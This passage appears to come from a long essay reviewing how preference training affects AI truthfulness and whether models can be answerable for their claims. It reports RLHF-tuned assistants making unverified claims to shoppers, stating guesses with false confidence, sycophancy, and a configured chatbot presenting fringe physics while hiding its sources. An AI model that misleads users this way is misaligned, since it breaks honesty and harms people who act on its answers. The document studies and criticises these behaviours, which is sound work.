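| Admitted uncertainty when its information left this out | 62.3% | 9.7% |

The researchers also estimated the model's belief, p, from the probability it gave to each option when they asked about the feature as a multiple-choice question. They compared this with its claim to the shopper, y, which is 1 if it said that the statement was true and 0 if it said that it was false. Their index of indifference to truth is

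BI = 1 − | correlation between p and y |

The index is close to 0 for an honest speaker and for a consistent liar, whose claims reliably contradict their beliefs. It is close to 1 for someone whose claims have nothing to do with their beliefs. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's claims came to depend less on its beliefs, while the model did not become much more confused about the products. This conclusion assumes that the model's multiple-choice answers reflect its beliefs, which is reasonable but not certain.

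The size of the effect probably depends on the setting. Shoppers who rate an assistant before discovering what they have bought will reward good news whether or not it is true. In the shopping scenarios, RLHF increased unverified claims by 55.6%. The increase was about 9% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and about 4% on political questions. The behavior seems to have spread beyond shopping, but in a much weaker form. Both models in the RLHF experiments were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current commercial models make unverified claims.

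### Confidence in numbers and in words

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model consistently gave its top answers too much probability, lowering that probability would improve its predictions of text, so training would remove most of the error.

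Preference training has no built-in correction to keep a model's probabilities in line with how often its answers are right. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B a probability of 30%, and on questions like this A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.3 points, tuning at β = 0.1 raises A's probability to 98%. A user who sees only one answer is then more likely to get the right one. But A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's probabilities no longer show how uncertain the answer is.

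Early evidence came from two charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to options on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse afterwards. The charts cover only one model, and they can't show which part of its post-training caused the change.

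A model can also have calibrated probabilities but misleading wording. In *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, so its calibration is perfect. But it states every answer as plain fact, and a user who believes them all will be wrong 15 times. DeVilling proposes that the model state answers plainly when its confidence is above 90% and add stronger warnings as its confidence falls below that.

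DeVilling blames RLHF for the mismatch, arguing that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty so consistently that "truth carries no gradient". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to annotators' preference for fluent, assured answers. The research described earlier supports the claim that raters and reward models favour a confident tone. But his conclusion is too strong. Raters in Anthropic's public dataset favoured truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. DeVilling's description is most accurate when raters can't check the answer.

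The wording of recent models' answers still gives users little help in telling right from wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. The strength of the hedging separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

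The study also included questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place the user meant. Models attempted an answer anyway in 471 cases but first mentioned the gap or stated their assumption in only 27. Over half of the attempts were wrong.

### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage guessing through the tests they use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gave partial credit.

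They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and charging t / (1 − t) points for each error. Answering is then worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. One that is 80% sure would expect to gain 0.2. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

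The argument explains why a developer who wants high test scores has a reason to train models to guess, but not how much guessing this causes. Raters also differ from exam graders, because a rater who recognises that a guess is wrong can penalise it by preferring an honest admission of ignorance. This penalty depends on the rater's competence.

Suppose a developer wants a 75% threshold, so raters should give 1 point for a right answer and take away 3 for a wrong one. If they notice only a third of the errors and reward the rest as correct, a wrong answer earns on average

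(1/3)(−3) + (2/3)(1) = −1/3

Guessing now raises the model's expected reward whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If raters notice a quarter of the errors or fewer, even a wild guess does so. A team can therefore follow careful instructions to penalise guessing and still teach the model to guess, because its raters miss most wrong guesses.

### How often current models guess

The best recent comparison comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models had no search engine, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. The researchers calculated what they call the hallucination rate:

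wrong answers / ( wrong + partly right + unanswered )

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it fails to give the right one. It mostly measures guessing, but it also counts sincere mistakes, where the model had no reason to abstain.

In November 2025, the rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model that knew far fewer of the answers. A year later, the leading models still differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

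General ability can't explain this spread. In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on the firm's overall intelligence index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% guessing rate, while GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. Those results come from the question set used in September, which is not comparable with October's. They imply the following results per 100 questions.

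| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7 or 8 | 19 |
| Unanswered or partly right | 42 or 43 | 18 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 50 | 63 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 42 | 43 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | about 28 | about 6 |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly better for someone who can easily check each answer, for example by running code. Argon is much better for someone who will act on the answer and suffer if it is wrong. The two models score almost the same under Artificial Analysis's penalty of one point per error.

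The spread suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing and have made different choices or given it different priority. It doesn't show which part of training accounts for the differences. Google could have achieved Argon's low rate through preference data, automatic rewards for abstaining or something else. The rate can also rise from one model to the next, as it did from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

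Incentives have shifted slightly towards what Kalai and colleagues wanted. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its overall index in which 5% of the score depends on not guessing and 10% on factual accuracy. Encouraging a model to bluff can now slightly lower its developer's score, but the rest of the index measures other abilities.

AA-Omniscience covers obscure facts well, but fewer than 2% of its original questions had answers that first became available in 2025. A low guessing rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond sensibly to news that contradicts its training data. To do that, the model must treat an answer as possibly wrong even though its training data supports it, whereas AA-Omniscience mostly rewards recognizing when it has no answer.

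### Fringe physics and an impossible star

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) examined fringe claims. Two physicists on the team chose twenty papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. Ten were on gravitational waves and ten were on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains.

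The team uploaded each set of papers to a custom version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The physicists then asked eleven basic questions and marked the full answers out of ten.

| Version | Typical marks | Can a closed formula express the fine-structure constant? |
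|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 6–10 | No valid formula exists, only speculative numerical fits |
| Version with fringe papers | 0–2 | Yes, in several ways |

Collins and colleagues say that the non-physicists on their team could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help. A rater in preference training who had no physics background would have had the same difficulty, and the fringe answers were fluent and detailed.

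The study is weaker evidence about what RLHF can't teach, because the model was following an instruction to present certain papers as the truth, as a human actor might, and had not been retrained. A model that refused such instructions could not summarise an outdated textbook on its own terms or help a novelist invent a physics for another world. The low marks therefore show how easily someone can configure a misleading assistant and hide that from its users. A test of scientific judgement would supply the same papers without the instructions and check whether the model noticed that physicists reject them.

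The unmodified model distinguished mainstream from fringe physics fairly well, and it could have done so without raters who knew any physics. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the mainstream's dominance of technical writing on the internet. On this view, the model reproduces the balance of what people have published, which fails when that balance is wrong or the topic is too new or specialised to have one. They argue that specialists learn what to ignore through years of contact with colleagues.

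They also asked several models to write up, for a physics journal, an impossible detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. The supposed detection was of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low.

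The limit on a neutron star's mass is in many textbooks, so the models were probably trained on it. But the request was for writing, and checking the finding would have interrupted a task the user seemed to want finished. Raters reward completed tasks, and one who didn't know about neutron stars would have had no reason to prefer a reply that included an objection. Collins and colleagues don't report asking the models directly whether such a star could exist, which would have shown whether they lacked the fact or failed to use it. The result is more an illustration than a measurement, because the paper doesn't say how many models were tested or how often the prompt was run.

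### Remedies

Training models to abstain works best for facts they don't know. Kang and colleagues' method is simple for short answers. They find the questions the model usually gets wrong and reward "I don't know" on those. The training carried over to new questions of the same kind, so shared parameters can spread caution as well as overconfidence. However, the model may withhold answers it could have given, and users may like it less. DeVilling cites work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful but made them seem less helpful. Tuning the model on user ratings afterward may undo the gain in truthfulness.

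Abstention is also the wrong response to a false premise. "I don't know" would be a poor answer to the request about the neutron star, because the model should know that the discovery is impossible. Developers could instead add prompts containing deliberate errors to the preference data and have raters reward the replies that correct them. Writing these prompts takes expertise, but judging the replies takes little, because the person who planted the error knows where it is, as did the contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT.

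Rewarding calibrated confidence preserves more information than a choice between answering and abstaining. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, developers can use a reward based on the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950:

1 − ( y − q )²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.76 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.60 if it states 100%. This reward alone would give the maximum score to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, so developers have to add a reward for being right.

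The method requires y, so it works only on questions whose answers someone can check. Developers have to hope that a model that learns to report its confidence honestly about trivia and arithmetic will also do so about a treatment plan. The model must then express its confidence in words that users understand. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be uninformative. If it is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer, users can't tell which answers to check.

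Of these remedies, only retrieval, which lets a model search for documents and use them in its answer, can supply missing facts. It is the obvious remedy for recent events. For example, a search in November 2026 would have found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a machine-checked proof. But the model first has to recognise that it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low guessing rates may suit retrieval even if they know relatively little, because they are more likely to look up what they don't know.

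However, an answer based on retrieval is only as good as its sources. Collins and colleagues' fringe assistants also used a form of retrieval, but drew on ten bad papers instead of a search engine. Someone still has to judge which documents to trust, and preference data may be a poor guide. In the Search Arena votes, irrelevant citations helped an answer about as much as citations that supported its claims.

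*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects. A system could assert or deny a claim only if it also provided a certificate, meaning evidence the public can inspect and challenge, such as a set of sources together with a computation others can audit. Otherwise, it would have to return "Undetermined" and give a reason. High confidence would not be enough, because readers can't learn from a probability what the claim rests on or how to dispute it.

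This is a philosophical proposal that Jülich illustrates with a political chatbot, and it leaves a great deal to whoever sets the standard of evidence, since ten viXra papers could also count as sources. But the rule would have exposed the fringe assistants, because a physicist who saw their list of papers would have known within minutes what was wrong. Those assistants could mislead people partly because their instructions stopped them from revealing their sources.

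## What answerability means in a professional community

Jülich's certificate would let readers inspect the evidence for a claim, but nobody would have to defend the claim if a reader found a flaw in it. A licensed doctor, by contrast, is answerable for her advice. Others can challenge it, and she must then give reasons, correct it or bear the consequences.

### Reliability, causation and liability

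Reliability is how often a source is right, and a source can be reliable without being answerable. A thermometer measures a fever more reliably than a doctor's hand, but nobody expects it to justify the reading. A bad doctor's advice is usually wrong, but the doctor is still answerable for it. Users who know that a source is right 99% of the time know how far to trust it, but not who will deal with its mistakes.

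Causing an outcome doesn't make someone answerable for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example in which two people meet on a bus and later marry because another passenger didn't take the empty seat between them. That passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody can ask them to justify it.

Legal liability means the law can make someone pay damages or a penalty. A hospital may have to pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers knew nothing about the treatment and have no decision of their own to defend. A physicist who publishes a wrong result has usually broken no law, but colleagues will still expect an explanation.

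Philosophers disagree about whether being open to punishment is a separate kind of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) distinguishes three kinds. An attitude is attributable to someone if it reveals their character, even if they have no reasons for it. For example, a mother may be unable to stop caring about her son, a serial killer, even though she thinks he is worthless. Asking her to justify this would be pointless, but her caring shows what she is like. People are answerable when others can assess their reasons, and accountable when others may also sanction them, if only by expressing anger.

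Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In Shoemaker's example, a husband gives his wife flowers she dislikes every anniversary, and in another version he has several affairs. Shoemaker thinks the husband is only answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith replies that in both cases he owes his wife reasons for how he has treated her, and that the affairs are simply more serious.

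Smith's view fits professional life well. A medical panel can ask "Why did you do this?" about a late letter or a fatal overdose, then decide how severely to respond. However, Smith counts people as answerable even when nobody is in a position to demand their reasons, whereas a professional community has to provide someone who can demand them.

### The four parts

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as an official or a doctor, must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court or professional body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information isn't enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. For Bovens, an actor is held to account, rather than merely supplying information, only if consequences are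 possible. The forum need not impose any, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity.

Bovens was writing about government, but the philosopher Robert Brandom finds a similar obligation in ordinary speech. In his 1983 essay *Asserting*, Brandom (2019) argues that someone who asserts a claim lets others rely on it and takes on a duty to justify it if challenged. Suppose a pharmacist tells a doctor that a drug is safe in pregnancy. The doctor can repeat this and refer anyone who doubts it to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist can't defend the claim, the doctor must find other reasons for it or stop making it. A claim stands until someone challenges it, and sometimes the challenger needs a reason too. A nurse who reports that a patient looks pale needn't justify the claim unless someone gives a reason to doubt it, such as bad light.

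In Brandom's account, a failed defence deprives the claim of its authority, while in Bovens's account the person may also suffer. Peers can penalise someone for repeated mistakes only if they know who made them, so a professional community also needs a record. Answerability therefore has four parts:

- Others may challenge the claim.
- The speaker owes them reasons or a retraction.
- The record of what the speaker said follows them.
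- Peers can impose consequences.

Suppose a doctor gives the standard dose of a blood thinner to a patient with failing kidneys, and the patient bleeds badly. At the hospital's case review, a colleague asks why she didn't reduce the dose. She says she was at the end of a long shift and had not seen the kidney test. Her tiredness explains the mistake but doesn't justify it, so she has to accept that the dose was wrong. The review goes on her file, where a later panel can see whether she has made the same mistake before. Her colleagues may require her to retrain, or refer her to a disciplinary tribunal if the failure was serious. They may also change how the laboratory reports urgent results, so the next patient benefits even if nobody punishes the doctor.

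Physicists went through a similar process after September 2011, when the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team had spent months looking for a mistake and invited others to find one. Some members kept their names off the first paper because they wanted more checks. This makes sense on Brandom's account, since signing the paper would have committed them to defending it. By February 2012 the team had found a badly connected optical cable that had distorted the timing. A neighbouring experiment then measured a speed consistent with that of light, and OPERA corrected its result. Two of its leaders resigned in March, after colleagues voted on a motion of no confidence. The original preprint is still public alongside the corrected version.

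### Learning what to ignore

Anyone can object to a physics result, and physicists would have no time for other work if they answered every objection, so they have to know which ones deserve a reply. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that people learn this by joining a group. Harry Collins, a sociologist who also worked on the fringe-physics study, has followed gravitational-wave researchers for 45 years.

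Collins describes expertise as socialisation. Children learn a language and basic moral ideas from their families, then more specialised skills at school, and finally the ways of a profession from the people in it. New scientific ideas usually come from small groups whose members meet often, trust one another and admit strangers cautiously. Members have to be honest about what they observe, or the joint project fails. They also learn to pick out the few papers worth reading. Collins illustrates the difficulty of doing this with his own publications. He counts about 250, but Google Scholar lists 503. About 40 of the extra items have a single citation, and the rest have none.

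Collins thinks people can be experts without doing the practical work themselves. He argues that they can learn to speak as specialists do by spending long enough talking with them. He twice passed tests in which he had to answer questions as a gravitational-wave physicist would.

Collins thinks reading the internet is different because it contains every opinion and no group has decided which ones to leave out. He imagines a newborn who can read and has access to the whole internet, but has no family. The baby would be conscious, unlike (he assumes) a language model, but would still have no stable picture of the world. He concludes that language models lack an upbringing, whether or not they also lack consciousness.

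Part of this argument no longer holds up, because the unmodified GPT-5.1 could not have distinguished mainstream from fringe physics as well as it did if text contained no usable signs of what to ignore. Citations, textbooks and critical reviews all contain evidence of experts' judgement. This evidence is scarcest for new work, since physicists may have rejected a paper in conversation without anyone writing down why. Collins accepts that critics like him may be wrong, and says it would be informative to find out how a model had overcome the problem.

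His argument is stronger on commitment. A newcomer to a research group learns which papers to skip, but also that colleagues will remember a careless claim and trust them less. Reading about this practice doesn't by itself make anyone subject to it. However, members of a small, trusting group who ignore the same papers can all miss the same mistake.

### Hard cases

Answerability is always to someone, and a person can be answerable to one group but not another. A researcher whose paper is rejected usually can't find out who recommended rejecting it. The journal's editor knows who the anonymous referee is, and may ask them to support a criticism, keep a note of careless reports and stop sending them papers. The referee is answerable to the editor but not to the author or the public.

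If an anatomy textbook's author has died, a lecturer who is asked why a diagram looks wrong can't pass the question back to the author. On Brandom's account, the lecturer must then defend the diagram or stop teaching from it. The publisher can correct the next edition. The book may be as reliable as ever, but it is answerable only in the sense that living people have taken on defending it.

A medical student has to give reasons for a diagnosis, but the supervising doctor approves the treatment and bears most of the consequences if it goes wrong. This resembles what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, in which a minister answers to parliament for the civil service and officials answer to the minister. He points out that this can be unfair to whoever is at the top. Medical tribunals instead try to establish whether each doctor's own work met professional standards. The student is partly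 answerable and becomes more so as supervisors hand over decisions.

A machine-checked proof is the hardest case for answerability. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure, took mathematicians many years and tens of thousands of pages. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the start-up Axiom Math had turned it into a formal proof that a computer can check, although no human had fully understood the original. Every step now has a reason, but no person can give all of them, so the best reply to someone who doubts a step is to run the checker again.

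People still have to answer for the translation from ordinary mathematics into formal code. In May, researchers at Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result contained many errors. Independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work. A mathematician who relies on it must be ready to defend the translation, but not each step of the proof. So a claim can deserve belief even if nobody can fully explain it, provided there is a trustworthy way to check it. A treatment plan has no such check, so a patient has a greater need for a doctor who can defend it.

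### Who answers for an AI's proof

Most academic publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, in refusing to list AI tools as authors. Lance Fortnow quotes the committee's reason in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), which is that the tools "cannot take responsibility" for the work. Pennock (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that carry out research independently in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*. Scientists who use these systems must oversee the work, disclose what the system contributed and answer questions from other scientists and the public. These duties resemble a supervisor's, except that the scientist bears all the responsibility.

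Mathematicians argued about the rule throughout 2026. In June, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people signed. It reserves credit and responsibility for humans, and makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of any published result they obtained with AI. But OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, a Quanta Magazine article from November 2026.

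OpenAI's practice raises what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders often can't tell who in an organisation did what. Fortnow describes a paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. After a blog post named the researchers who had prompted the AI and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company deserved the credit, and Fortnow agreed in this case. A company can correct a paper, and its reputation can suffer if it doesn't. In August, Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians had accused the company of misconduct over ten AI-generated results. But a reader who doubts a step in a proof needs a person who will discuss it, and can't identify that person from a company's name.

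Listing Claude tells readers what found the proof, but not who will deal with an error in it. The disagreement is partly about credit, and on that the critics have a good case. Some mathematicians refused to sign the Declaration because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof could sometimes deserve authorship. Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, accepts in *Quick clarification on authorship* that limiting authorship to humans is a political position and doesn't follow from the concept of an author. Another critic suggests in a newsletter post, *The Leiden Declaration*, that faster progress may require people to give up credit.

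Someone still needs to answer questions. A paper could credit Claude with the proof and name a mathematician who has agreed to defend or retract it. That would address the publishers' concern about responsibility, but it wouldn't satisfy those who signed the Declaration to keep credit with people.

Any such arrangement depends on authors disclosing what AI did. The same Quanta Magazine article reports that about half of new mathematics papers did so by late November. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician De Bie (2026) describes checking every new preprint in two fields during one week in September for any mention of AI and, to encourage disclosure, writing politely to a set of authors about their responsibility to report their methods.

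### How well professions hold members to account

Peer review is the most familiar way for scientists to challenge one another, and it misses most serious errors. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers that each contained nine major errors inserted for the study. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of them in the first paper, and training made little difference.

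Mathematicians have stricter standards of proof, but their referees miss things too. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so they are better evidence of imperfect checking than of false theorems. Quanta Magazine also describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced it in 2013, found problems, and believed he had fixed them. The final argument ran to more than 500 pages, and a formal check confirmed it only in November 2026. Anyone could challenge the proof during those 13 years, but checking it was a huge amount of work.

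Discipline can be slow even when the stakes are high. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a twelve-child study in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Ten of the thirteen authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004. The journal didn't retract the paper until February 2010, and Britain's General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register that May. One case can't show how long discipline usually takes, but here parents had twelve years to act on the claim before his profession removed him.

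The structure of professional self-regulation is a reason to expect leniency. Cranefield and Oren cite work by Day and Klein that describes it as a bargain in which members of a profession get a monopoly on practising it in return for policing one another's competence. The people judging a colleague therefore understand the work, but they may also sympathise with the accused or want to protect the profession's reputation. Harsher discipline has its own drawback. Cranefield and Oren also cite March and Olsen's argument that people who expect to account for their actions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. A doctor, for example, may order a test that the patient doesn't need because it will look good in a review.

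Doctors and scientists can still be answerable despite these failures, because Bovens's definition requires only the possibility of consequences. But a remote possibility does little to protect a patient. The failures also suggest that answerability screens new claims poorly and works mainly by correcting them later, so the speed of correction matters a great deal.

OPERA corrected its mistake within a year, whereas the vaccine paper stood for twelve. One difference is that physicists at a neighbouring experiment could time neutrinos themselves, while outsiders had no access to the twelve children's medical records. If that explains much of the gap, a profession may correct mistakes faster by giving challengers access to the evidence than by imposing harsher penalties.

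## Whether preference training can make a model answerable

A chatbot can already apologise for an error, explain its reasoning and offer a corrected answer, and raters can reward it for doing so. When a doctor does these things at a case review, she is also meeting an obligation, because her colleagues may demand reasons, keep a record and impose consequences. Critics argue that preference training can teach a model to behave like the doctor but can't put it under her obligation. In premises, the argument is:

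1. To be answerable for a claim, a speaker must take part in the norms that govern it, and not only match them.
2. Preference training fits a model's answers to the approval that a reward model predicts.
3. Raters approve sample answers in advance. They don't hold the model to a claim that it later makes to somebody else.
4. So preference training produces models that conform to norms without taking part in them.

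### Matching a norm and taking part in it

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguished norm conformance from norm participation. An image-captioning model that outputs "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers conforms to a norm about using the word. A person who says the same thing can also answer a friend who objects that the animal is a leopard, for example by pointing to its stripes. They can also dispute the norm itself and ask who has the authority to set it. Participation means treating a norm as a reason that people can offer, request and challenge.

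Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate model would never need to defend itself. He replies that accuracy presupposes a single correct set of norms, which a category such as "weed" probably doesn't have. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although biologically they are fruit. More labelled examples could not have settled that case, because the dispute was over whose classification should apply. The psychiatrists' disagreement about how often a chatbot must say that it is not a professional was similar. A formal proof, by contrast, is valid if it follows Lean's rules, whether or not its author can defend it.

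Models have come closer to participation since 2022, when Schlangen was writing about GPT-3. A current chatbot can explain why a farmer calls a plant a weed and a botanist doesn't, and can argue about whether the category is useful. If participation only meant exchanging reasons in conversation, some models would already participate to some degree. In a later lecture, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) added a requirement that better answers alone can't meet. He argued that participation rests on people recognising one another as persons, who have reasons to care about themselves and can therefore suffer for a broken commitment.

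### Approval in advance

Preference training fits answers to predicted approval, but raters can approve of giving reasons. They can also compare two replies to a user who has found a mistake and prefer the one that admits it. The model then learns to imitate someone who follows the norm of giving reasons and admitting mistakes.

People also learn norms through approval. Schlangen cites a study by Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some correction or clarification. Medical students learn what a good diagnosis looks like partly from which ones their supervisors accept. We don't take this as evidence that doctors merely conform. If a trained model can't take part in norms, the reason must be something other than having learnt through approval.

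The premise about timing is harder to rebut. A contractor who ranked answers about blood thinners in March will never hear about the patient who followed a different answer in September. A user can return to a conversation and give a thumbs-down after discovering an error. But while one complaint about a doctor can lead to a hearing about that patient, the developer pools the user's rating with others to train a later version. Suppose users have approved 8,000 of 10,000 answers about drug doses. One more complaint lowers the approval rate from 80% to 79.99%, and the next reward model will score such answers almost exactly as before.

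The premises show that preference training doesn't give the patient anyone who owes them an explanation, but they leave open whether a trained model would behave badly if the patient challenged it. Researchers can test how a model responds to a challenge. Whether a chatbot can owe anyone anything is a question about its standing, which philosophers have approached by asking whether people can sanction a chatbot.

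### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model with only pretraining doesn't meet the first requirement. Fine-tuning for correctness may change that, but they think users still can't sanction the model.

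Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list the conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions:

- People keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track how often a chatbot is right, and RLHF arguably makes a model sensitive to people's verdicts. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests, which would probably require them to be conscious or to care about something. If chatbots have no interests, losing credibility can't be bad for them.

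One objection is that a weight update is itself a sanction, because the developer responds to complaints about an answer by making that answer less likely. Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer keeps a kind of record and responds to it, but calling the recalibration a punishment seems odd.

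How convincing this argument is depends on what sanctions are for. If their purpose is to prevent the next mistake, recalibration does everything a sanction should. But sanctions also give people a reason to rely on a speaker, because the speaker has something to lose by misleading them. Retraining can't supply that reason if the model has nothing to lose. Schlangen adds that a developer can copy a chatbot or restore it from a backup, and that retraining offers "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate".

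Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position and think chatbots make what they call proto-assertions. A toddler makes one when someone asks what she did today and she answers "zoo!" Her answer is close to an assertion, although she may only partly understand the words and has no reputation to protect. A thermometer doesn't make proto-assertions, because it can't explain or defend a reading and doesn't switch between stating facts and telling stories.

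This describes chatbots better than a simple yes or no, but it doesn't settle who must correct a mistake. If a toddler wrongly tells a visitor that nobody is allergic to nuts, her parents have to correct it, however well she understands assertion. The choice of word matters even less for users who only want information. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the reply that a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker informs travellers just as an employee's would, whatever philosophers call it. But a traveller who misses a flight because the announcement was wrong needs to find an employee.

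Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, favors broadening the concept of responsibility to include chatbots. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe that friend in particular a true statement and a good reason for it. Löhr argues that people can't describe a conversation with a chatbot without words such as "stated" and "promised", which imply this kind of obligation. In his view, either the chatbot isn't speaking, and nobody has the words for what it does, or it can be responsible in some wider sense.

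The choice is less stark than he suggests, because people often use such words loosely. A hiker can complain that "the map says there's a bridge here" without thinking the map owes anyone an apology. A broader concept would also change little in practice. Users would be entitled to demand a correction from the chatbot, which they already do, but the chatbot would still have nothing to lose.

### Whether optimisation rules out norms

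Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the stronger claim that no system governed entirely by optimisation can respond to norms. To do so, it would have to treat some boundaries as absolute and halt when one is threatened, even if continuing would score higher. RLHF instead reduces all values to a single score. If accuracy scores 100 points and pleasing the user scores 101, the system will sacrifice accuracy. Sarma concludes that sycophancy and invented citations follow from the design, and that no amount of further training can eliminate them.

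In the formula for the training objective's best policy, the factor exp( r / β ) is never zero, so no finite reward can rule an answer out completely, though it can make the probability extremely small. If a forbidden answer scores 10 points below a refusal and β is 0.1, training divides the answer's odds relative to the refusal by e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. No user would notice the difference between that and an absolute boundary. In practice, boundaries fail mainly because the reward model doesn't detect a violation or the policy hasn't learnt to avoid it in a new situation. Better training can reduce both problems but can't guarantee that they never occur.

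Sarma's argument also assumes that a deployed model is maximising its reward as it answers. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is used only during training. Afterwards, the language model's parameters are fixed, and it generates text from the probabilities they produce. Sarma answers a similar objection about people, whom evolution optimised for reproduction, by arguing that evolution produced mental mechanisms that don't themselves pursue reproductive success. Optimisation may likewise have given a trained model a mechanism that refuses certain requests without calculating any reward, but only research on the model itself could show whether it did.

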